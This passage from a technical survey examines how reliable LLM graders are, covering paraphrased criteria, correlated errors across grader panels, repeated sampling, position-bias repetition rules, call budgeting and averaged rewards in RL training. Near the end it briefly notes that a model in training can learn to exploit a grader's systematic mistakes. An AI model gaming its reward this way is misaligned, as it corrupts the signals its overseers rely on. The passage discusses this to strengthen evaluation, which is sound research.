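Let s be 0.9 and l be 0.2. If two wordings in five are loose, the average is 0.62 and the case counts as unsafe. If three in five are loose, it is 0.48 and the case counts as safe. The verdict depends on the share of loose wordings, and adding more wordings in the same proportion won't change it. On 141 of the 200 cases, DeepSeek's verdict depended on which of the two policies it applied. A majority vote over a mixture of the two would mostly follow whichever policy had more versions.

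A criterion's meaning can drift unintentionally during rewriting, especially when a pipeline selects wordings by how graders behave. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, chose among revised criteria by how well they separated good answers from bad ones and how closely different graders agreed on them. Of the revisions chosen this way, 17.84% no longer fitted the task. Filtering for meaning first brought the figure to zero, and average accuracy in picking the better of two answers rose from 49.0% to 49.9%. Ordinary paraphrases should drift less than these deliberate revisions, but the result is still a warning against selecting paraphrases by how well verdicts agree.

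Agreement between graders can't reveal the drift either. In one test from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), four rounds of unchecked revision to a checklist cut the share of correct outputs that passed from at least 97% to 5.6%. All three Claude graders had the same 5.6% pass rate because they all applied the same altered checklist.

The automatic check that Weng and colleagues released wouldn't catch a change such as "must not" to "should avoid", because it only compares lengths, makes sure the text has changed and looks for the words that name the verdicts. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a better automatic check. A language model compares each revised criterion with the original and rejects it if the requirement, the direction of scoring or the severity has changed. It must decide this without considering whether the revision improves agreement. For a short policy that a team will use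 thousands of times, it is also practical to have people check five versions on Weng and colleagues' six dimensions.

Versions of a criterion with different standards can still be useful if their verdicts aren't averaged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses three warning signs to score the risk that a panel's verdict is wrong. One is a shift in judgments when the answers are swapped, the rubric is stricter, or the rubric asks for evidence first. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the panel's majority was wrong on 37.1% of all items and on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. With the best of four simpler risk scores, the error rate in the lowest-risk half was 26.5%. The test sets had only 83 items, and the comparison doesn't show how much the changed rubrics contributed.

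### Reversing the criterion

Even if a grader gives the same verdict under every equivalent wording, that verdict may depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A language model reversed the meaning of one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged the same answer against the original and reversed criteria. It gave the same verdict on both in 83.2% of cases when the answers came from a Gemma model and in 67.8% when they came from a Llama model.

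| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. If a criterion requires an answer to recommend a drug and the reversed form requires it to advise against the drug, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither. But an answer that meets one form can't meet the other, so the two verdicts should still be related, and here they were almost unrelated. Given how often the grader returned "not met" for each form, two unrelated verdicts would both be "not met" on 82.3% of Gemma's answers and 64.4% of Llama's, which is close to the observed figures.

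The grader also often erred when the criterion stayed fixed and the answer changed. Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The grader told the two apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. The grader is a small, old model, so these results are weak evidence about current graders.

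They do show why stability under paraphrase isn't enough. A grader that returns "not met" for almost every answer will do so under every paraphrase, so the paraphrases share the same error. A reversed criterion can expose this without human labels, provided the reversal is a strict negation, so that every answer meets exactly one of the two forms. The shares of "met" verdicts under the two forms should then add up to 100%. For the Qwen grader, they added up to 18% on Gemma's answers and 38% on Llama's, though some of that shortfall may come from reversals that weren't strict negations.

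## Varying the prompt, the sample or the model: a study of nine graders

A team that can make five calls per item can use five wordings of a prompt, five samples of one wording, or five different models. The best choice depends largely on how often the five verdicts are wrong about the same items, because averaging can't correct an error they all share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in errors for nine models.

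### The effective number of votes

The nine graders came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each item, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items in the main test come from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. At temperature zero, the graders were wrong on 28% to 36% of items.

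Kohli then calculated how strongly errors were correlated in each of the 36 pairs of graders. The average correlation, ρ, gives the effective number of votes for n graders:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n scores each have error variance v, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their mean has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The mean of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. Nine graders count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical.

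| Prompt or setting | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 0 | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 0.394 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse | 0.399 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.393 | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.456 | 1.94 | 69.2% |

With the reworded prompt, for example, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.394), or 2.17 votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning made the graders' errors more alike. Adding more graders of the same kind would help little, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. A separate test, closer to ordinary grading, used pairs of answers from RewardBench and gave 1.99 votes.

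Some of this overlap could come from disputed items, where several graders may choose the same reasonable minority reading and all be marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli also simulated graders that had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but made their errors independently. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. The best single grader, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% with one call instead of nine. On the three other test sets, including RewardBench, the best grader beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a team needs labelled items to identify it. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

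Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 graders on the same three kinds of language task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. But the number depends on what the panel is for. They also compared the share of graders choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, and by that measure the 32 graders were as informative as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human labels, depending on the task.

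The choice of graders makes some difference. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate graders and replaced at most two of them with others that made different mistakes. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight cases, even though the replacements ranked only 15th to 32nd individually. The gains were measured on the same items used to select the graders, so they may be smaller on new ones.

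### Several prompts for one model

The 0.394 in the table is the correlation between different graders' errors when Kohli gave all nine the same reworded prompt. It shows that a new wording doesn't make different models' errors less alike, but it doesn't measure how much one model's errors change between wordings. That change determines how many votes five paraphrases count as.

For yes/no verdicts, there is a simple way to estimate this. If a grader is wrong on a share e of items under each wording and changes its verdict on a share d, the correlation between its errors is

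ρ = 1 − d / (2e(1 − e))

In JudgeSense, rewording changed about 6% of factuality verdicts, after subtracting noise. For a grader that is wrong on 20% of items, that implies a correlation ρ of about 0.81. The next table shows the effect of different correlations.

| Error correlation | 3 calls | 5 calls | 9 calls | Unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39, as between Kohli's models | 1.69 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
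| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, five paraphrases are equivalent to 1.19 independent votes, and adding more paraphrases can never raise that above 1.25. This fits JudgeSense's figures, which leave room for only small gains in accuracy.

Prompts that differ more have less correlated errors. The Prompt Lottery study reported how well its wordings matched human scores, separately and combined. Once the agreement that comes from matching human scores is removed, those figures imply error correlations of roughly 0.40 on Upheld, 0.57 on Topical-Chat and 0.71 on LLM-Arena. Five wordings would be worth about as much as five of Kohli's models on Upheld, but only 1.3 independent votes on LLM-Arena. Some of the wordings also changed the criteria, so true paraphrases would probably have more correlated errors.

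Models also differ in quality, and including weaker ones can outweigh the benefit of the extra votes. Suppose a team averages scores whose errors average zero. Averaging its best model's scores over five prompt wordings, with an error correlation of 0.8, would leave 84% of that model's squared error. Averaging the scores of five models, with an error correlation of 0.39, would leave 51% of their average squared error. The five-model panel is therefore better unless its members' average squared error is more than about 1.6 times the best model's.

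A higher number of effective votes isn't always an improvement. Adding random noise to a grader's scores raises the number by making the errors less correlated, but it makes the scores less accurate. The correlation also doesn't measure how far a grader's scores are too high or too low overall, which is part of the shared error.

Giving some graders on a panel a different version of the prompt may also help less than it seems. Li and colleagues replaced one grader's verdicts at a time with those it gave when the options appeared in another order. In 86 of 91 comparisons, that grader's errors stayed more closely tied to the other graders' errors than they would have if the same share of its verdicts had changed at random.

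### Prompts or models

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether to vary the prompt or the model. In the Prompt Lottery study, Subasic and colleagues combined verdicts across wordings, across models, and across both, and found that combining across wordings gave the most reliable results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff concluded that the choice of model matters most and recommended averaging over two or three models.

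The two studies measured different things. The Prompt Lottery study defined reliability as agreement between verdicts and found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation in agreement, so it is unsurprising that one model given several wordings of a prompt produces more consistent results than several models do. Some of that consistency comes from repeating the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of averaging. The study compared results combined across wordings with human scores, but it didn't use human scores to compare varying the prompt with varying the model.

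Vaugrante and Hagendorff did compare their graders with people. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each model used four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail, giving 120 designs per task. The main outcome was bias, the average difference between a grader's scores and the human scores after conversion to a 1–7 scale.

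Bias can be close to zero even when a grader misjudges most individual sentences, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. For sentiment, the average size of the bias was 0.07 points, but the average error on a sentence was 0.37. For toxicity, the figures were 0.16 and 0.61. The next table shows the average change in each measure, in points, when only one part of the design changed.

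| What changed | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error per sentence | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Changing the model had the largest effect only on sentiment bias. Changing the scale had the largest effect on toxicity bias, mainly because graders gave much higher toxicity ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. Without that scale, the model would have the largest effect on toxicity bias too. But on the average error per sentence, which matters more for grading individual answers, the model had the smallest effect of the three for toxicity and the second largest for sentiment.

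A third task gives better evidence that the model matters. The graders checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Switching models changed 4.1% of verdicts, changing the prompt detail changed 2.5%, and changing the reasoning effort changed 2.0%. This task had no baseline from repeated identical runs, so some of these changes may be noise. On the 47 answers that the graders disagreed on most, the figures were 36.5%, 17.5% and 13.5%.

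The same study tested groups of three graders on the rating tasks. Averaging three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the size of the bias by 27.9% for sentiment and 18.6% for toxicity, compared with a single grader. When the prompt and scale could differ as well, the reductions were 37.0% and 34.6%. If the three biases were independent and centred on zero, averaging would reduce their typical size by 42%, so the models' biases must have been partly in the same direction.

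Averaging over three scales reduced toxicity bias by 25.2%, but by only 4.6% without the −3 to 3 scale. Averaging over three levels of prompt detail reduced bias by less than averaging over three models did. The shortest prompt was a simple instruction, while the longest described each score, set out reasoning steps and gave many examples, so this wasn't a test of paraphrases. The longest prompt reduced the average error on toxicity from 0.68 to 0.50 points. Averaging over all three prompts therefore combined the best one with two worse ones, and it might have been better to use the longest every time.

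Together, the studies support using several models to reduce a grader's overall tendency to score too high or too low. Rewording the prompt can't remove the part of that tendency that comes from the model. Using several models is useful for estimating how toxic a set of answers is, or for applying a fixed pass mark. It helps less with ranking answers, because shifting every score equally doesn't change their order. Neither study shows whether five paraphrases or five models would give more accurate verdicts on individual answers.

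### Repeated sampling

Repeating one prompt is the simplest option, and it can produce large gains. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, published in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each question in RewardBench 2 and succeeded if the right answer had the highest score. At a temperature of 1, averaging eight samples instead of one raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising 14.4 points to 79.2% and GPT-5.4 nano rising 19.1 points to 71.4%. Eight samples from nano were about as accurate as one from GPT-5.4, for 40% of the cost. About 70% of the gain came from the first three samples.

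The gain is hard to interpret because the study counts every tie for first place as wrong. Single whole-number scores often tie, while averages of eight scores rarely do.

| Samples per answer | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |

With eight samples, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer more often, but it also picked a wrong one more often. In practice, a team choosing the best of four answers would break ties at random. If every tie were between the right answer and one other, this would raise the two accuracies to 81.9% and 83.8%, so the gain from repeated sampling would be only 1.9 points. If a random choice were right in a third of ties, the gain would be 4.5 points. Repeated sampling probably makes the grader more accurate, but by much less than 9.8 points.

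Yagubyan estimates that a vote needs 11 trials to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time, but this figure is an average over easy and hard questions. A single trial matched that majority 86.6% of the time, and reaching 90% took three trials. On the 15 questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 trials weren't enough to reach 95%.

That majority is only the grader's own usual verdict, and the competing answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so making dozens of calls to choose between them may have little value. Repeating the prompt with the answers in the same order would also leave position bias in place, whereas Yagubyan's random orders averaged it out.

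Repeated samples can also be cheaper than paraphrases, because the provider charges for the prompt only once when a single request asks for several samples. In the cost study, eight samples from GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one. For the same money, a team could run five wordings in separate requests, or somewhat more if the provider discounts text that the prompts share.

The error formula from the first section can compare these two options. Eight samples of one wording leave a version effect of τ² and noise of σ²/8, while one sample of each of five wordings leaves τ²/5 and σ²/5. The five wordings have the lower error if

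τ² > 0.094σ²

So paraphrases are a better choice than repeats if the variance of the version effect is more than about a tenth of the noise variance, provided the paraphrases are equivalent and equally good. New versions also did better than repeats in Xu and colleagues' equal-budget test with shuffled score levels.

A better prompt may help more than either. In the cost study, adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one sample and by 2.1 points with eight, at almost no extra cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 with that sentence and eight samples had the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost of a single sample from GPT-5.4.

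### An equal-budget experiment

None of these studies compares repeated samples, paraphrases and different models on the same items with the same number of calls. An experiment could do so with five models and ten wordings that people have checked for equivalence, using items with human scores or an answer key. Each model would score every item eight times under each wording at a temperature of 1, and once under each wording at temperature zero, where noise usually adds less to the error of single readings. The researchers could then assemble all the methods from the same set of verdicts:

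| Method | Models | Wordings | Samples of each prompt | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Paraphrases | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Panel of models | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both varied | 5 | 5, one per model | 1 | 5 |

Comparing eight samples with five wordings would show which is better for about the same money.

The design should prevent a lucky choice of prompt or model from deciding the result. The researchers should average the results for repeated sampling over all ten wordings, since any one wording might be unusually good or bad. They should also use a separate labelled set to find the best single model, then compare the panel with that model's repeated samples and paraphrases. Otherwise the panel could look good only because it was compared with a weak model.

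Every method should use the mean score and break ties at random. The main outcome measures should be error on each item and accuracy in choosing the best answer, with overall bias reported separately. Agreement between verdicts would be a poor outcome measure, because shared mistakes increase it.

The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose exactly one of two methods is right on 6% of items. With 2,400 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.06/2,400), or half a percentage point, so a difference of one point would be just large enough to detect. The experiment would need 450 verdicts per item, or about 1.1 million in total. That is roughly half as many calls as Xu and colleagues made in their rubric study.

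## Cutting the cost: repeating only where verdicts are unstable

Averaging requires many grader calls when several parts of a prompt vary at once. If a grader compares two answers against three criteria in one prompt, there are two answer orders and six criterion orders, so a team that also writes five wordings has 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 versions. Six well-chosen versions give most of the benefit of using all 60. A team can further reduce the number of calls by stopping early on items whose verdicts are already stable.

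### Six calls instead of sixty

| Call | Answer shown first | Wording | Order of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | X | 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | X | 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 4 | Y | 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 | Y | 5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 6 | Y | 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

Across the six versions, each answer comes first three times and each criterion order appears once. If the effects simply add up, slot bias and the effect of criterion order cancel out as they would over all 60 versions. The variance from wording falls to 22% of its original size, compared with 20% for the full set, which uses the same five wordings. The full set reduces noise more and is better at averaging out interactions, such as a wording that matters only when X comes first.

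Six prompt versions drawn at random would reduce each source of variance to about a sixth. That is enough for wording and criterion order, but it would typically leave 41% (1/√6) of the slot bias, because one answer may come first more often than the other. The simplest plan is to split the answer orders evenly and choose everything else at random.

### The price of a training step

Training multiplies these numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to train a small model on 321 prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and each training step covered 32 prompts. With a separate call for each criterion, a step takes 32 × 8 × 7.44 calls, or about 1,905. The 50 steps cost about $12 in grading, which gives these estimates for more versions:

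| Versions | Calls per step | Calls in 50 steps | Cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,905 | 95,000 | $12 |
| 3 | 5,714 | 286,000 | $36 |
| 5 | 9,523 | 476,000 | $60 |

The grader was the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much in another test. At that ratio, five versions would cost $300 to $360. A run of 1,000 steps would cost 20 times as much with either grader.

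Extra calls don't always improve the verdicts. On their 80 chatbot conversations, combining three or five verdicts from the same model raised Gemini's exact agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. These results, too, come from single runs.

Prompt caching lets providers charge less for openings that many prompts share. A language model reads a prompt from left to right, and what it computes at each point depends only on the text so far. A provider can therefore store the computation for an opening and reuse it when another call begins the same way. The reuse stops at the first difference, even if all the later text is identical, so the question, the answer and any fixed instructions should come before the part that varies.

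Suppose the shared text is 2,000 tokens long, the varied part is 200, and stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. With the varied part last, five versions cost as much as 3,800 tokens at full price: 2,200 for the first call and 400 for each of the others. With the varied part first, they cost as much as 11,000. The discount doesn't cover the grader's reply. If each reply costs as much as 500 tokens of prompt, the totals rise to 6,300 and 13,500, so putting the varied part last makes five versions cost 2.3 times as much as one, rather than five times.

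Swapped answers benefit less because the prompts differ from the first answer onwards. Some providers charge extra to store text, and calls that start at the same moment may miss the discount because no copy is stored yet. Moving the instructions to the end also changes the prompt, so a team should check how it affects verdicts.

Autorubric also has a response cache, which returns a saved reply when it receives an identical request. The cache has to be off when measuring a repeat baseline, or the grader will appear perfectly consistent.

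### Repeating until both orders agree

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, let each pair of answers determine how many calls it gets. Their rule has three steps:

1. Call the grader once in each order.
2. If one answer has more votes than the other, stop and return it as the winner.
3. If the votes are level, call the grader again in both orders. After 12 rounds, or 24 calls, return a tie.

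If the grader picks different answers in the two orders, each answer gets one vote, so the rule stops at the first round in which the grader picks the same answer in both orders. The MT-Bench rule would call the pair a tie after one conflicting round.

The Spotify researchers based the rule on their finding that graders are nearly always consistent in at least one of the two orders. If a grader prefers X and also favours the first slot, it picks X every time X comes first. When Y comes first, the preference and the slot bias conflict, and the verdict can vary. A single vote for X in that order is enough to decide the result, because X wins every call in the other order and Y can no longer match its total. Over 12 repeats in each order, both orders gave mixed verdicts on only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the grader and dataset.

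The logistic model from the OSCAR analysis gives another reason to like the rule. With no limit on rounds, the odds that the first agreeing round favours X are

e^(γx + β) × e^(γx − β) = e^(2γx)

The position effect β cancels. A biased grader needs more rounds, but its preference doesn't shrink towards one half as it does with averaged probabilities.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested three unnamed models at a temperature of 0.1 on 3,419 pairs of preferred and rejected answers and 1,449 pairs of search results that clearly differed in relevance. The table shows the average number of calls per pair, including those for a second method that also uses the grader's stated confidence.

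| Grader | Answers, basic rule | Answers, with confidence | Search results, basic rule | Search results, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-1 | 3.60 | 2.69 | 3.58 | 2.65 |
| LLM-2 | 3.33 | 2.59 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| LLM-3 | 9.43 | 4.71 | 4.83 | 2.93 |

The basic rule averaged 4.65 calls, 81% fewer than the 24-call vote, and was as accurate in every case. It was also clearly more accurate than a single round. However, the paper reports accuracy only relative to the 24-call vote and doesn't explain how it scores ties. Part of the advantage over a single round may come from fewer ties.

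The results also show why one correction for a whole dataset isn't enough. On one set of answers, LLM-1 favoured the first slot on 30.3% of pairs and the second on 32.6%. These preferences nearly cancelled out, so its net bias was only about one point even though position affected 63% of the pairs.

The rule works less well for a noisy grader. The next table compares two imaginary graders on one pair. The steady one always picks the better answer when it comes first and picks it 20% of the time when it comes second. The noisy one has no position bias and picks the better answer 60% of the time in either order.

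| Grader | Method | Average calls | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | One round | 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Steady | Stop at first agreement | 9.3 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Steady | All 12 rounds | 24 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Noisy | One round | 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Noisy | Stop at first agreement | 3.8 | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Noisy | All 12 rounds | 24 | 79% | 10% | 11% |

Stopping early loses nothing with the steady grader, but with the noisy one it nearly triples the rate of wrong winners compared with the full vote, because two matching verdicts are weak evidence. At temperature zero, conflicting verdicts would mostly repeat until the limit. Using a new wording in each round might prevent this and also average out some of the wording effect, though Vardasbi and colleagues didn't try it.

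The second method is meant to stop sooner on pairs that will end in a tie. A linear model estimates g, the gap between the two answers' vote shares, from the grader's stated confidence, and the limit becomes 12(1 − g) + 1 rounds. This lowers the average to 3.0 calls but slightly reduces accuracy.

There are two reasons to doubt this saving. First, the researchers fitted the linear model on a tenth of the pairs, using 24 calls for each. The paper says its averages include those calls. With at least two calls for every other pair, the average would then be at least 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.2, but five of the six reported averages are lower. If the figures leave those calls out, the true average is about 5.1, which is more than the basic rule needs. Second, the formula gives no saving on pairs that position decides completely, where g is 0 and the limit is 13 rounds. The estimates of g were probably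 too high for those pairs, so the method stopped early on them.

A similar approach works for yes-or-no verdicts under different wordings. The evaluator runs two wordings first and adds three more only if the first two verdicts disagree. Suppose 80% of wordings give the right verdict on an unstable item. A majority vote over five wordings is then right 94% of the time, and the two-stage version 93% of the time, with about three calls on average. If the first two wordings disagree on 6% of all items, roughly the rate on JudgeSense's factuality task, the average across all items is 2.2 calls.

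### Predicting when one call is enough

Subasic and colleagues trained a classifier to decide after one verdict whether an item needs more. The classifier, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, reads the conversation and the grading prompt and predicts whether the original prompt's score will match the majority score over five wordings of the prompt. If it predicts a match, the pipeline keeps the first score and skips the other calls.

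Predicting which verdicts are unstable seems to require training. In an early comparison, four trained classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 84% to 91%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't trained for the task, scored 49% with only instructions and 45% with a few examples. On the main test, the final classifier skipped 69.4% of the stable items and flagged 85.1% of the unstable ones. With grading prompts that weren't in its training data, it skipped 66.2% of the stable items.

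The paper says this reduces the average from five calls to 1.99. It first calculates that items which go through the full process need 4.247 calls, because the pipeline can stop after three matching scores. It then computes

0.6942 × 1 + 0.3058 × 4.247 = 1.99

This treats 69.4% as the share of all items that the classifier skips, but it is the share of stable items. By the paper's own count, only 44% of items with numerical scores are stable. The classifier also wrongly skips 14.9% of the unstable ones, so the share it skips is

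0.44 × 0.6942 + 0.56 × 0.1494 = 0.389

The average is then 0.389 × 1 + 0.611 × 4.247, or about 2.98 calls. That is 40% below five calls, not 60%, and more than a fifth of the skipped items should have had more calls. An appendix describes the labels in reverse. If the classifier used that coding, the average would be about 2.5 calls, but nearly a third of the skipped items would have been skipped by mistake.

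At three calls per item, a team could run three wordings on every item without a classifier, and three versions already gave most of the benefit in the experiment with shuffled score levels. Subasic and colleagues trained their classifier on about 370,000 examples, whose labels came from running five wordings, and didn't compare it with other methods at equal budget. Averaging scores also requires a prediction of how far the first score will be from the mean, which the classifier doesn't provide.

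### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed number of calls can give more of them to the items with the most variable scores. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) first scores every item the same number of times to estimate its variance. It then gives each remaining call to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. It deliberately sets these estimates high, so that a few similar scores don't make an item look settled too soon.

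The researchers had two small graders score each of 1,000 answers 30 times per quality, then simulated different ways of dividing calls among the answers. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness with 50,000 calls, the largest error on any answer was 0.41 points if the calls were shared equally and 0.27 with the researchers' method. Equal sharing had an error of 0.29 even after 100,000 calls, so their method needed about half as many calls for similar accuracy.

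Few teams can use this method directly, because the equal-sharing stage alone took about 20 calls per answer. Saha and colleagues also repeated a single prompt and measured error against the grader's own average score, so the method reduces only noise. If each call drew a new version of the prompt, the same procedure would also reduce the version effect.

How unevenly to divide calls among items depends on the goal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive a general formula for the division in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*. To keep the worst error small, each item's number of calls should be proportional to its variance. To minimize the total squared error, it should be proportional to the item's standard deviation.

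For example, suppose 500 calls are available for 100 items, and the verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.6 on 10 of the items and 0.1 on the rest. Giving every item five calls leaves an average squared error of 0.009. If each unstable item instead gets 20 calls and each stable item gets about three, that error falls by half.

The same paper shows that when several graders are available, all of an item's calls should go to the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. A grader that costs 1 and has a variance of 0.4 is better than one that costs 5 and has a variance of 0.1. This assumes that every grader is right on average, which real graders aren't. On the paper's real data, the error seemed to level off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the graders' average scores differed from the target scores.

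Variance estimates are unreliable with only a few calls per item. If 20% of a grader's verdicts on an item differ from its usual verdict, three calls will all agree 52% of the time. Agreement among three verdicts therefore doesn't show that an item is stable, but disagreement is a good reason to make more calls on it.

### Passing difficult items on

More calls to the same grader may not help with an item it can't judge well, but the item can go to a stronger grader or a person instead. Suppose a call costs 1 unit with a cheap grader and 10 with a stronger one, and the cheap grader's verdicts conflict on 20% of pairs when the order is swapped. Judging every pair in both orders with the cheap grader, then only the conflicting pairs in both orders with the strong one, costs an average of 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 units per pair, compared with 20 for using the strong grader throughout.

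Tests by Ba and colleagues suggest how much human checking could help. Their risk score ranks a panel's verdicts from most to least trustworthy. The two right-hand columns are estimates that assume the human checkers make no mistakes.

| Test set | Panel's error rate | Error rate in the lower-risk half | Errors left if people check the riskier half | Errors left if people check a random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
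| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| HaluEval (made-up content) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% |

Choosing items by risk therefore leaves far fewer errors than choosing them at random. A simpler score can achieve much of this reduction. The best of four simpler scores had error rates of 22.2%, 8.1% and 7.9% in its lower-risk half. Several versions of the prompt aren't always necessary either. On HaluEval and MMLU, the number of verdicts works out to one per grader for each item, so the risk score must have relied on comparing the graders' verdicts.

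Neither approach finds errors that every version and every grader share, such as the unanimous errors of Kohli's nine graders. Human checkers should therefore also review a random sample of items with unanimous verdicts.

### Training on averaged rewards

No published experiment seems to compare a model trained on averaged rewards with one trained on rewards from a single prompt, so the evidence for averaging in training is indirect.

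Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, warn that a model in training can learn to exploit any systematic mistake its grader makes. To reduce this risk, they use a program to check criteria that have a definite answer, such as a time or a number. A language model only extracts the value from the response, without seeing the correct one. This reduced the number of bad responses that passed, but the researchers didn't test averaging.

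The training method that Yu and colleagues use, called GRPO, also affects which version effects matter. It compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If a wording adds the same amount to all eight answers' rewards, the subtraction removes it, leaving only effects that differ between answers. The whole group should therefore be graded with the same wording, because mixing wordings would favour some answers over others.

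Averaging doesn't always reduce the advantage an answer gets from a flipped verdict. Suppose eight equally good answers should all get a reward of 0.8, but one gets 0.9 because a single verdict flipped. Its advantage, normalized by the group's standard deviation, is 2.65. If the team averages three versions and the flip happens in only one, the answer's lead shrinks from 0.1 to 0.033, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantage is still 2.65. Averaging is more useful when the answers differ in quality, because the real differences then outweigh the reduced error. If a group's rewards differ by no more than the grader's usual variation, it may be better to skip the update.

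Another option is to use one version for each group and change it at random from step to step, which needs no extra calls. A model could no longer gain consistently by exploiting the quirks of one wording, but it would still learn from the shared error, and the rewards at each step would be as noisy as before.

A fair test would train the same model with one fixed wording of the grading prompt, with a wording that changes at each step, and with verdicts averaged over three wordings. People or a different grader should then judge the results. In Rao and Callison-Burch's training run, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039 when measured with the grader that had supplied the rewards. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written answers to the same prompts, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance.
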